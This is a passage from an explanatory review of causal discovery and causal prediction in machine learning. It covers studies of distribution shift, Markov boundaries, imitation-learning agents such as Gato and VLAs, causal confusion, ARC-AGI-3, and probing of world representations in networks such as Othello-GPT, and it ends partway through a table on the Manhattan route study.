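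Causal discovery methods usually selected no variables as causes. Nastl and Hardt ran invariant causal prediction, which looks for predictors with a stable relation to the target, on six tasks, and it selected causes in one. PC, a classic method, selected causes in four of 14 tasks. For unemployment, PC selected a person's occupation and the number of weeks they had worked in the past year, though weeks worked is more plausibly a result of unemployment than a cause.

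Nastl and Hardt may have put some features in the wrong group, so they trained another 468,000 models to check. They removed causal features one at a time, added other features to the arguably causal lists, and tried 500 random subsets for each task. The only exceptions came from the task of predicting whether a pupil would answer a question correctly. Models for that task did better in the new domain without the column for the skill being tested, such as rounding. The skill is clearly a cause of the answer, so this exception does not support the case for causal predictors.

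Nastl and Hardt say that the results do not contradict the worst-case theorems. Those theorems require the features to include every direct cause of the target, and the target's mechanism to stay the same. Social scientists rarely expect the second condition to hold. For example, smaller classes improved teaching results in Tennessee, but much less in California. Nastl and Hardt also suggest why using all the features might work. If two places have the same kinds of people in different proportions, and each kind has the same outcomes in both, the best prediction rule for one place is also the best for the other.

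### Stable features and causal features

Machlanski and colleagues replied in 2025 that Nastl and Hardt's study had tested its own lists of causes more than the causal theory. They looked at the study's charts of concept shift, a change between domains in how a feature relates to the target, for three tasks where the causal lists had done especially badly: income, public health insurance and voting. Many features on those lists had the largest shifts. These included place of birth and race in the income task, and age and difficulty seeing in the insurance task. Many features outside the lists had little or no shift, so a model that used them gained reliable information.

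Machlanski and colleagues argue that a causal mechanism should not vary like this, so either the labels are wrong or hidden causes are interfering. They criticise Nastl and Hardt for not checking stability before calling a feature causal. But that check could make the theory impossible to refute, because anyone could stop counting an unstable feature as a cause after the fact. It could also exclude real causes, since place of birth may affect income more in some regions than in others.

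Machlanski and colleagues also simulated a case where the causal predictor wins. The target y depends on a causal feature x and a set of other features r:

y = ax + s(b · r) + noise

The numbers a and b are fixed. In training s is 1, and in the test it is either 1 or −1, where −1 reverses the effect of r.

The errors are easy to calculate if r is a single feature, a and b are both 1, and x, r and the noise are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The causal predictor learns to output x. Its error is sr plus the noise, so its average squared error is s² + 1. The all-features predictor learns to output x + r. Its error is (s − 1)r plus the noise, so its average squared error is (s − 1)² + 1.

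| Effect of r in the test | Causal predictor | All-features predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training (s = 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Half as large (s = 0.5) | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| None (s = 0) | 1 | 2 |
| Reversed (s = −1) | 2 | 5 |

The all-features predictor has the lower error when (s − 1)² is less than s², which simplifies to s > ½, meaning that r keeps more than half of its training effect. Over many domains, its average error is lower if the average s is above ½, even if the effect sometimes reverses. For example, if the effect of r is unchanged in four domains out of five and reverses in the fifth, the average error is 1.8 for the all-features predictor and 2 for the causal predictor. Someone who cares most about the worst domain would still choose the causal predictor, because its error there is 2 instead of 5.

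This calculation does not depend on which feature is a cause. If the effect of x reverses and that of r stays the same, the causal predictor's error is 6 and the all-features predictor's is 5. The causal predictor is safer only if the causal relations are the stable ones. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, causal features likewise performed better only after a strong shift.

### Hidden causes that differ between places

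Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, attribute the apparent instability of causal features in real data to hidden variables that differ from place to place and affect both the features and the target. For example, a state's economic policies may influence both household income and who receives food stamps. The relation between income and food stamps could then differ between states even if income has the same direct effect everywhere.

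In a simulation that illustrates the problem, the target rises with X within every environment, but a hidden variable shifts the environments relative to one another, so a line fitted to the pooled data slopes down. IRM and REx produced a similar error. Adding a few facts about each environment, such as its average value of X, recovered the upward slope. Features that carried information about the hidden variable helped more, even though they did not cause the target.

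For the paper's presentation at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), Reddy and colleagues showed how five methods performed on eight real datasets as the list of features grew. One of them, Group DRO, gives extra weight to the groups with the largest errors. The table gives average accuracy in new domains:

| Method | Causal features | Arguably causal features | All features |
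|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| REx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

For most methods, nearly all the improvement came from moving to the arguably causal list. Adding the remaining features, which nobody thought were causes, raised XGBoost's accuracy by only 0.3 points and slightly lowered the accuracy of three other methods. The accuracies are averages over five random settings, which may understate how well methods that need careful tuning can do.

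The researchers also looked at cases where a longer list of features improved accuracy, and calculated how often a given quantity changed in the helpful direction. This share is the "sign consistency" score. For concept shift, which should fall, the score was between 0.89 and 0.94 for every method, so when longer lists helped, they usually also made the relation between features and target more stable. For the amount of information the features carry about the target within a single domain, which should rise, XGBoost scored 0.89 and the other methods between 0.64 and 0.78.

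This fits the hidden-variable explanation but does not prove it. The researchers could not observe the hidden variables in the real datasets, so they inferred them from changes in the data that altered mechanisms could also produce. They asked the language model GPT-4o for possible examples of such variables. A related ICLR paper, *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency* (Abbavaram, Verma and colleagues, 2026), reports that boosting, the family of methods that includes XGBoost, handles such shifts better than methods designed for new domains.

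### Choosing columns with a causal graph

Researchers can use a causal graph to select features without discarding the target's effects. The Markov boundary of a target consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. Under standard assumptions, the remaining variables add no information about the target once the values of those in the boundary are known. In the medical assistant's graph, the Markov boundary of the disease contains all three other variables, including painkillers.

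Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary*, tested this idea on 3,450 simulated tasks with 40 to 1,000 features. They trained six kinds of model, once on all the features and once on only those in the true Markov boundary. Using only the boundary reduced the typical error by 35% for ridge regression, a simple linear method, and by 24% for a neural network. The reduction was 12% for TabPFN, a network pretrained on millions of simulated tables, and only 4% for XGBoost, which already ignores many useless features.

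The benefit comes from having less to estimate. In ordinary linear regression with bell-curve data, the expected extra error is:

σ²p / (n − p − 1)

Here p is the number of features, n is the number of records and σ² is the variance of the noise. With 1,000 records and a noise variance of 1, the extra error is about 0.02 for 20 features, 0.25 for 200 and 4 for 800. If only 20 of the 800 features matter, knowing which ones cuts the extra error from about 4 to about 0.02, even when nothing changes between training and testing.

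Finding the boundary from data was much less useful. One causal discovery method, GES, finished only 9% of the tasks with 80 features and none with 100, while another, Grow-Shrink, could handle 200. At that size, the features Grow-Shrink chose improved ridge regression in 99% of the tasks but TabPFN in only 37%. Leaving out a feature that belongs to the boundary does more harm than including a useless one, because more data will eventually correct for a useless feature but cannot replace missing information. For TabPFN, selecting features was likely to beat using all of them only when the selection included roughly 80% of the true boundary.

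The same trade-off may help explain Nastl and Hardt's results, since a short list of certain causes will miss a lot. But Wan and colleagues used the same causal graph for training and testing, so they did not test whether the boundary helps after a distribution shift.

### World models with and without a graph

Agents need to predict the results of actions, and a causal graph might be more useful for that. Ghosh and colleagues tested this in July 2026 with 1,240 models of small simulated worlds. In one world, agents have to open two doors in the right order, and in another they have to pass each other in a narrow corridor. The models learned from recordings of expert agents whose actions the researchers had partly randomised. At σ = 0.5, for example, half of each agent's behaviour came from the expert and half was random.

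Some models also received a causal graph that a discovery method had estimated from the recordings. The graph controlled how much each input could influence the predictions. Training with more randomness improved both the graphs and the predictions, so models with better graphs also predicted better when agents behaved in unfamiliar ways. When Ghosh and colleagues compared models trained with the same amount of randomness, the link between graph quality and prediction disappeared. Having the graph made no direct difference to models that could see the whole state of the world.

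A network that sees everything can learn which inputs matter from random actions, because these reveal effects that an expert's habits would hide. The graph did help when agents could see only part of their surroundings and when the researchers changed the layout of the world. In those cases it limited the influence of misleading inputs. But a deliberately corrupted graph was worse than having no graph.

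Very high levels of randomness also made models worse at coping with new layouts. The researchers' bound on the error is proportional to 1/√(Nσⁿ), where N is the number of recordings, σ is the share of behaviour that is random and n is the number of agents. If a tenth of behaviour is random, going from two agents to four takes 100 times as many recordings to keep the same bound. The proof covers only worlds with a limited number of separate states. Ghosh and colleagues also warn against having real robots act randomly without additional safeguards.

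Building a causal graph into the model had mixed effects in *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models*. Ding, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave eight existing designs an added layer that learns a causal graph, and tested each design on four simulated worlds. They intervened by changing something in the starting state, such as the position of one of three bodies pulling on each other by gravity. The model then had to pick the correct next state from several candidates. In the gravity world, the share of correct choices rose from 12% to 24% on average. Across all four worlds, the causal layer improved results for 21 of the 32 design-world pairings, made no difference to one and worsened ten. It also made some predictions without an intervention much less accurate. In a simulated chemistry world, one design's accuracy ten steps ahead fell from 78% to 25%.

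The causal layer may not account for most of the gains. The new versions also went through extra stages of training, with access to the true state of the simulation when it was available. In a further test of one design in the gravity world, the original scored 11.5%, the full new version scored 31%, and a version with the new training that bypassed the causal layer scored 28%.

### Small shifts, large shifts and the wrong mechanism

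These tests replaced a general claim, that causal predictors cope better with new conditions, with a conditional one. Their advantage depends on how large the shift is and which mechanisms it alters. The medical assistant's two rules, treating painkillers as a sign of illness or ignoring them and declaring everyone healthy, show how quickly the answer can change. Out of 1,000 people, they get this many right:

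| Conditions | Painkiller rule | Ignoring painkillers |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 935 | 900 |
| 2% of people have a standing prescription | 918 | 900 |
| Everyone has a standing prescription | 100 | 900 |
| No standing prescriptions, but an epidemic makes 60% of people ill | 860 | 400 |

The painkiller rule performs better until about 4% of people have standing prescriptions. In the epidemic, the mechanism that causes the disease changes, and the supposedly safer rule does far worse. Someone who had the whole causal model and knew which mechanism had changed could choose the better rule every time, an advantage that comparing lists of features does not measure.

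## 2022 to 2026: large multi-task agents built without a causal model

The argument that an agent can act well without modelling its surroundings predates deep learning. In *Intelligence without representation* (1991), Rodney Brooks described mobile robots built from layers of simple reactions. The lowest layer steered the robot away from anything its sonar detected. A second layer made it wander, and a third made it head for distant places. The layers had no shared map of the room, so if someone moved a chair, the robot sensed it in its new place without having to correct anything.

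Brooks objected to the convention that a robot needs "an objective model of the world with individuated entities", which comes close to describing a causal graph. He did not rule out every kind of internal state. A historical article that borrows his title, *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes his later remark that people often criticised him for advocating "absolutely no representation".

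In 2022, a single network learned hundreds of tasks by imitation. This made it harder to argue that an agent with many tasks would need a model even if his robots, which did only a few things each, did not.

### Gato

*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) introduced DeepMind's Gato, a 1.2-billion-parameter model that uses the same weights to play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm. The researchers trained it on 604 tasks, nearly all of them simulated control tasks.

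They first turned everything into tokens, the units that language models read and write. A motor command between −1 and 1, for example, falls into one of 1,024 equal bins, and the bin's number is added to 32,000. A command of 0.5 becomes token 32,768. Each time step consists of the tokens for what the agent observes, then a separator, then the tokens for what it does. The result is one long sequence, and a transformer learns to predict each token from the ones before it. But it does not learn to predict all of them:

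| Data | How it becomes tokens | Does Gato learn to predict it? |
|---|---|---|
| Text | One of 32,000 pieces of words | Yes |
| Button presses | A whole number below 1,024 | Yes |
| Motor commands | One of 1,024 bins | Yes |
| Joint angles and other sensor readings | One of 1,024 bins | No |
| Images | Squares of 16 × 16 pixels | No |

The formula for the training error contains a switch, m, which is 1 for text and actions and 0 for everything else:

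error = −Σ m(l) × log p(s_l | s₁, …, s_{l−1})

Here s_l is the token at position l. Since m is 0 for images and sensor readings, Gato's training doesn't reward it for predicting what its surroundings will do next, only for predicting what an expert would do.

The experts were other AI systems, each trained by reinforcement learning on one task. Reed and colleagues recorded them and kept the episodes that earned at least 80% of the expert's best sustained score. Many tasks look alike, so Gato normally reads part of a successful demonstration before it starts, to identify which task it faces.

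Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 tasks, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the expert. It matched or beat the average human score in 23 Atari games. It passed 80% of the expert's score on 35 of the 45 simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World. Using a real robot arm, Gato stacked blocks of unfamiliar shapes about as well as a system built for that task alone.

These results come from conditions much like those in training. To test Gato on new tasks, Reed and colleagues withheld all data for four tasks, then trained a smaller version of the model further on a limited number of demonstrations of each. Earlier training on all the other data gave the best results for balancing a pole and for a robot assembly task. For collecting apples in a maze-like world, earlier training on similar worlds was enough. Earlier training did not help with the Atari game Boxing, where a network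 trained from scratch seemed to do better.

Gato's most impressive transfer was on the real robot. In the earlier robot data, the arm always stacked the red block on the blue one. After training on 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, plus some simulated ones, Gato succeeded 60% of the time. A network trained only on the new task succeeded 0.5% of the time. Gato's general training helped a great deal, but only after more training on the new task. In early tests, showing Gato a demonstration of a new task without changing its weights made no significant difference.

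### Learning by trying, and learning to predict

DeepMind's AdA (2023) adapts to new tasks without changing its weights. The company trained it by reinforcement learning in a simulated 3D world where the rules vary from task to task. For instance, two objects might turn into a third when they touch, and the agent may have to discover this itself. It gets several tries at each task and remembers the earlier ones. On unfamiliar tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players.

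AdA has no built-in causal graph, but it is a weaker example than Gato of doing without a model, because its training method also taught it to predict future rewards. AdA also chose its own actions during training, so its experience included many interventions, while Gato learned from recordings of others.

Later imitators also began to predict more than actions. RoboCat (2023), DeepMind's successor to Gato for robot arms, learned to predict future images as well, and could pick up a new task from 100 to 1,000 demonstrations. Gallouédec, Beeching and colleagues (2024), in *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent*, measured whether such predictions help. Their agent, JAT, is less than a sixth of Gato's size. They combined two errors:

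error = κ × (error in predicting observations) + (1 − κ) × (error in predicting actions)

With κ at 0, JAT learns only to imitate, like Gato, and it averaged 94.5% of the expert's score on six tasks. The average rose to 99.1% with κ at 0.005, but at 0.5 predicting seemed to hinder learning. A little prediction therefore helped, though six tasks are a small sample and the starting score left little room for improvement. Across its full range of tasks, JAT's results were uneven. It reached 99% of the expert's score on BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds with written instructions, but only 14% on Atari.

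### The driver who waits for the brake light

The main worry about agents like Gato is that imitation can teach the wrong reason for an action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. A network learns to drive from recordings that show the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The light and the brake nearly always go together in the recordings, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. When the network is driving and a pedestrian appears, the light is off, so it does not brake. A network trained without a view of the dashboard drives well, because it has to learn to brake for pedestrians.

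This is called causal confusion. It can be hard to notice, because a confused policy may score very well on recordings. Suppose a camera takes ten pictures a second, and the driver changes what they are doing once every five seconds. A policy that repeats the previous action is right in 49 pictures out of 50, or 98% of the time. But the 2% it gets wrong are the only moments when the driver decided anything, and if the car starts with the brake on, the policy will never release it.

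De Haan and colleagues produced the effect deliberately in five standard control problems, including the video game Pong, by adding the expert's previous action to the network's input. In Pong, this action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. Networks with this extra information needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as networks without it, or never did. In Pong, they predicted the expert's recorded moves better but scored fewer points when they played.

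The same pattern had already appeared in a realistic driving game. De Haan and colleagues reprint 2019 results from Dequan Wang and colleagues, who trained one network with the car's recent path and another without it. The network with the path predicted recorded driving better but drove only about half as far (145 against 269 on the researchers' scale). It also had nearly twice as many collisions, although these numbers varied widely.

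De Haan and colleagues' remedy has two stages:

1. They train one network to act with any subset of the variables. A list of zeros and ones, G, says which variables it may use in a given example, and they choose the list at random each time.
2. They try out different lists, either by letting the network act and recording its total reward or by asking the expert what to do in situations where the lists disagree. They then keep the list that works best.

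With 30 variables there are more than a billion possible lists. To avoid trying them all, the method assumes that each variable adds or subtracts a fixed amount, so it only has to estimate 30 numbers. On two simple control problems, the method picked out the right variables, and after a few dozen attempts the confused networks performed nearly as well as the unconfused ones. In Pong, it kept the ball and the paddles and discarded the number in the corner.

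The remedy shares a weakness with other methods that start from a list of variables. It worked less well when the researchers mixed the variables of one problem together. Asking the expert also failed to help in the Atari games. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that the tests used simplified settings with an added distraction, and that the method needs to interact with the environment. The paper proposes a simpler fix that needs only recordings, but it works only for policies that copy their own previous action.

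Several such fixes now exist, each for one form of the problem. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), nobody has shown that any of them works on another form. The one general remedy is to keep asking an expert what to do in the situations the policy reaches, which is expensive. Some researchers reject the causal diagnosis and blame feedback, in which a policy's small errors lead it into situations that the recordings don't cover.

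De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, predicting what the expert would do after any intervention requires the correct causal graph. This is limited support for the causal side, because the graph covers only which variables influence the expert's actions, not how the rest of the world works. A driving agent trained by imitation has to represent that pedestrians, and not dashboard lights, make people brake, but it doesn't need a model of why pedestrians step into the road.

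An agent that generates its own actions can make a second mistake, which Reed and colleagues call "self-delusion". Suppose half of Gato's demonstrations show experts stacking a red block on a blue one, the other half show them stacking a blue block on a green one, and nothing in view indicates which task Gato has. It picks a block at random, say the blue one, and this choice becomes part of its input. In the demonstrations, only experts stacking blue on green reached for the blue block first, so Gato continues as if that were certainly the task. Both tasks are still equally likely, because Gato's own random choice is no evidence about what anyone wants.

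Gato treated its own actions as observations, which in Pearl's terms confuses doing with seeing. Reed and colleagues reduced this causal problem by starting with a demonstration, which reveals the task before Gato acts. They changed the input and left the network as it was.

### Moving the camera

Most of Gato's successors in robotics are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. A VLA takes camera images and a written instruction as input and outputs movements. Designers usually start with a network that already handles images and text, then train it on robot demonstrations. Many VLAs succeed more than 90% of the time on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks such as putting a named object in a basket.

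Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed one aspect of these tasks at a time. The table shows how often four of their ten models succeeded:

| Model | Original | Camera moved | Robot starts in another pose | Instruction reworded | Objects moved or added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 81.5% | 77.1% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 71.8% | 34.3% |
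| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 61.0% | 70.4% |
| WorldVLA | 79.1% | 0.3% | 30.2% | 44.2% | 39.4% |

Moving the camera changes how the scene turns into an image, but not the physics of the task. This is the kind of sparse change used in the causal argument for giving a model separate parts, and UniVLA lost almost all of its score after it. WorldVLA, which also learns to predict future images, did no better. Part of the explanation is simply the camera setup. OpenVLA-OFT also has a camera on the robot's wrist, and without it the model scored 16.8% after a camera move instead of 59.7%.

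The fairly good scores for reworded instructions were misleading. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, it did about as well as before on one group of tasks. They then changed the goal, asking for the tomato sauce, for example, in a scene where the original task was to pick up the alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to carry out the original task. In training, the model could apparently identify the task from the scene alone, so it had learned a shortcut that, like the painkiller rule, worked until conditions changed.

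Moving the target object was also much harder for many models than adding irrelevant objects. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised positions. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), by Zhou and colleagues, combined changes to objects, positions, instructions and surroundings, and reported that models scoring above 90% on the standard test fell to zero. *VLA-GAUGE* (2026) counts 40 tasks in LIBERO-PRO and 10,030 in LIBERO-Plus.

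Newer models do better on LIBERO-Plus. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports an overall score of 84.6% for π0.5, the successor to π0. The seven scores that Fei and colleagues reported for π0 average about 56%. π0.5 has no built-in causal model. Fei and colleagues had already noticed that models with more varied training were usually more robust, which suggests that varied training is one way to improve robustness without any causal design.

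The same 2026 paper tests a policy that its designers split into separate modules for what to do and where to do it. The policy scored 88.1% with noisy images, the best of the 14 models compared, and rewording the instruction had little effect because a planner processed the wording first. But it scored only 9.8% when the camera moved. Separate modules help with a change that one of them was designed to handle, and none of these modules handled a change of viewpoint.

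The improvement on LIBERO-Plus doesn't mean these policies are robust in general. In November 2026, *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues) tested seven models with 22 kinds of disturbance, including blurred images, delayed movements and missing joint readings. Success rates fell from 79–97% to 40–63%. The best of the seven, π0.5, fell from 97% to 63%.

The averages hide near-total failures. When Chen and colleagues added distracting text to the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT kept only 0.4% of its normal success rate, though it kept about two-thirds after other changes to the wording. Five of the other six models kept more than half of theirs with the distracting text. An irrelevant object on the table did the least harm of the 22 disturbances, but it still reduced success rates by an average of 22% relative to normal. These results suggest that the policies don't generally distinguish relevant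 input from irrelevant input. Imitation alone probably doesn't explain the failures, since all seven models learned from demonstrations but failed under different disturbances.

### With and without a prediction of the future

If robustness requires knowing how the world works, policies that learn to predict the world should be more robust. Robotics researchers have been testing a version of this idea with "world-action models", which *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes as video models adapted to predict future observations together with the robot's actions.

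Comparing the two families directly is not very informative, because a difference in design between two world-action models can matter more than the difference between the families. On LIBERO-Plus, *ResWAM* (2026) lists two world-action models, LingBot-VA and Cosmos-Policy, at 69.5% and 71.5%, about the same as OpenVLA-OFT and well below π0.5. But *Faster-WAM* (2026) describes a world-action model that scored 78.3%, 26.8 points more than another one built on the same pretrained video model.

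*Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates three choices that such comparisons mix together: whether a policy starts from a video generator or a language model, whether it learns to predict the future, and whether it keeps predicting after training, when it acts.

The fairest test keeps everything else the same. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?*, added a prediction of the future to one VLA in four different ways. They also tried all four on π0.5, which already had extensive robot training:

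| Test | Without prediction | With prediction (range of four designs) |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus | 71.8% | 72.9–76.2% |
| Short two-armed tasks | 53.4% | 58.9–62.0% |
| Long two-armed tasks | 30.7% | 47.2–57.0% |
| Two-armed tasks, scenes randomly altered | 12.7% | 11.8–14.8% |
| Moving objects | 10.6% | 11.9–15.5% |
| Four tasks with a real robot | 45.0% | 56.3–73.8% |
| π0.5, two-armed tasks | 69.1% | 63.6–71.7% |

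Prediction helped most with long tasks and real robots, and much less when conditions changed, although the causal argument implies that the benefit should be largest then. On LIBERO-Plus the best design gained 4.4 points, and in randomly altered scenes two of the four designs did slightly worse than the plain policy. Two designs also made π0.5 worse. Ma and colleagues suggest that the new training objective can disturb what a network has already learned.

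Yu and colleagues found larger gains from a similar change. They took two world-action models and replaced the task of generating future pictures with an easier one, predicting a compressed description of the future. Each row below uses one network design throughout, and the scores are for a sample of LIBERO-Plus:

| Design | No prediction | Generating future pictures | Predicting a description |
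|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 45.6% | 55.3% | 64.5% |
| ImageWAM | 61.4% | 65.3% | 80.0% |

To test whether any extra task would have helped, Yu and colleagues trained the networks to describe the present instead. FastWAM then scored 44.6%, no better than with no extra task, so its gain depended on predicting the future. ImageWAM's score rose to 69.7%, which suggests that a little under half of its gain came simply from having an extra task.

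Yu and colleagues removed the prediction component after training, so the networks made no predictions while acting. Any benefit must therefore have come from what the rest of the network had learned. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) reports more future-oriented internal features in world-action models than in vision-language-action models (VLAs), but describes its evidence as associative.

Neither study tests for a causal model, and they hardly even test for a world model in the strict sense, because the network is not given an action and trained to predict its result. It predicts the recorded future from the current image and, in most designs, the instruction. Since the recordings show competent demonstrators, it learns what usually happens next under competent control. It could do this perfectly and still be unable to predict what would happen if the robot did something foolish.

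*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) describes a test in which a robot chooses its movements by their predicted effects. A vision-language-action model (VLA) proposes eight movements, a world model predicts the outcome of each, and the robot carries out the one predicted to come closest to its next subgoal. This raised the success rate on 16 tasks from 65% to 77%. With an untrained world model, the robot did worse than the VLA alone, so the gain came from what the world model had learned about the effects of actions.

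Success rose from 25% to 49% on variants of familiar objects, but stayed near zero on new objects or new kinds of movement, with or without the world model. The agent can only use a world model to choose among the movements its policy proposes, and on these tasks all the proposals were poor. The experiment supports a modest version of the causal view, in which predicting the effects of actions improves the choice between them. It doesn't support the idea that adding such a model is enough to make an agent general.

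World-action models also perform much worse under some changes to their tasks. *ΔWAM* (2026) presents one that succeeded 98.2% of the time on the original LIBERO tasks and 96.2% when the robot started in a different pose, a change that had reduced π0's success rate to 6.6%. The new model's success rate fell to 60.9% when the camera moved and to 58.4% when the objects were rearranged.

### Games without instructions

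Robots that imitate demonstrations can work without learning how anything works. The ARC Prize Foundation designed *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), a set of small video games without instructions, to require that learning. A player has to try things, work out what each action does and what counts as winning, and then win. At launch, people could solve every game, while the leading AI models scored under 1%.

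For eight months, this looked like the clearest evidence yet that systems trained on recorded text and images lacked something that people have. Then, in November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to the ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The 30-point difference shows that a score can depend heavily on the software around a model, such as how it keeps track of earlier moves, so it is risky to read a low score as proof that a model can't discover rules.

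GPT-6.2 Astra is a general-purpose model that was not designed around a causal graph. Its score is much stronger evidence than Gato's that agents can do without an explicit causal model, because the player has never seen the games' rules and has to experiment, which copying an expert would not replace. The robots' failures show that some policies without explicit causal models are fragile, but not that agents need such models, and the causal alternatives have yet to do better on the same tests.

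Such an agent's score doesn't show whether it has learned an implicit causal model. Suppose that stepping on a plate in a game opens a gate. A player who has worked out that the plate controls the gate would get full marks, but so would one who remembers only that a certain series of moves led to the exit. If the designers then connected the plate to a different gate, the first player would have one fact to correct, while the second would have to start again. To find out which kind of player an agent resembles, a researcher would have to make a change like that or examine what the network represents internally.

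## 2022 to 2026: what networks trained without a causal model have learned

Researchers who look for a causal model inside a network usually work in two steps. First, they record the network's internal activity as it runs and train a small separate model, called a probe, to predict a variable from that activity. Then they edit the activity until the probe predicts a different value, let the network continue running, and check whether its behaviour changes to match the new value.

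Reading a network's activity with a probe isn't enough to show that the network computes or uses what the probe predicts. Suppose a probe predicts from the medical assistant's activity whether a person is ill. The activity may hold only the facts in the person's record, and the probe may be inferring the illness from them. Researchers check for this by training the same kind of probe on an untrained network. Or the activity may include a good estimate of the illness that nothing later in the network uses. Researchers can test for this by editing the estimate, which would not change the diagnosis if the estimate is unused.

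### A board inside the network

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) combined the two steps in a study of the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The researchers trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data listed the squares played in each game but did not include the board or the rules.

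In new games, the move Othello-GPT rated most likely was illegal only 0.01% of the time, against 93% for an untrained network. To test whether it had memorised games, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without the games that began with it. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. A linear probe, which just adds up weighted signals, was wrong about at least 20% of the squares. A probe with one hidden layer was wrong about 1.7% at best, compared with about 26% when applied to an untrained network. Labeling every square "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time, so a probe can extract a good deal of information even from an untrained network.

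In the second step, they changed one square at a time in 2,000 positions, half of which could never occur in a real game. They compared the network's top moves with the legal moves on the edited board and counted the wrong and missing moves. The network averaged 0.12 errors for possible positions and 0.06 for impossible ones, compared with 2.68 and 2.59 without the edit. The impossible positions are the best evidence, because the network can't have memorised which moves are legal on a board that never occurs.

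The linear probe had failed because it was trained to predict whether each disc was black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*) found that the network instead records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. A linear probe can read this information, and adding a fixed vector to the network's activations is enough to change it. Yuan and Søgaard (2025, *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*) repeated the work with seven language models and found that all of them had learned the layout of the board.

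*MetaOthello* (2026) mentions similar findings for chess and notes that "world model" in this research means an internal state from which one can reconstruct the real state, not a model that predicts the next state. Even so, the edits show a small implicit causal model, since the network's moves respond correctly to interventions on the board. The training data made this easier because it nearly met Kori and Russo's conditions for learning the effects of actions. The players chose their moves at random, and the list of moves completely determines the board.

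### Plans in an agent trained only to act

Othello-GPT predicts moves but has no goal. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that solves Sokoban, a puzzle in which it must push four boxes onto four targets. It can't pull a box back, so one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible. The agent learned from rewards over 250 million steps, without being given a model of the game or trained to predict the next state.

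The agent's memory is a grid with one cell for each square of the puzzle. Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict from each cell the direction from which the agent would next step onto that square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than a second set given the puzzle itself. The first set's predictions, drawn as arrows, formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from both ends, and the agent sometimes replaced one that was blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait five moves before acting, its plans became more accurate during the wait.

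They then edited the plans. They built 200 puzzles in which the agent could take a short or a long path, and another 200 in which it could push a box by a short or a long route. Their edit marked the short route as unused and pointed the first step towards the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the puzzle the long way:

| Layer edited | Agent's path | Same, with a random edit | Box's route | Same, with a random edit |
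|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The agent therefore uses these signals to decide where to go. They include some effects of its actions, such as where the boxes will move. But the arrows describe what the agent is going to do, while a full causal model would also cover actions it does not intend to take. The evidence that it rejects bad plans comes from individual examples. The grid-shaped memory probably helped too, because it matches the puzzle's layout. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

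### Good directions and bad maps

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) doubted that making legal moves shows much. They describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. The only illegal move is to choose a full column, so a program that picks columns at random would almost always make a legal move without keeping track of anything.

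Three networks were trained on routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. Each route listed a start, a destination and a series of directions such as "north" and "east". One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with altered distances, and the third from random walks.

Two of their measures cover more than the next turn. Compression tests whether the network allows the same continuations after two different routes to the same place, given the same destination. Distinction tests whether it finds the continuations that are legal from one place but not from another. In the table, 1 is a perfect score. For the last column, the researchers replaced an average of one turn in ten with the legal turn that the network ranked lowest.

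| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction | Valid routes | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Nearly 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 6% |
| Shortest, distances altered | Nearly 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 4% |
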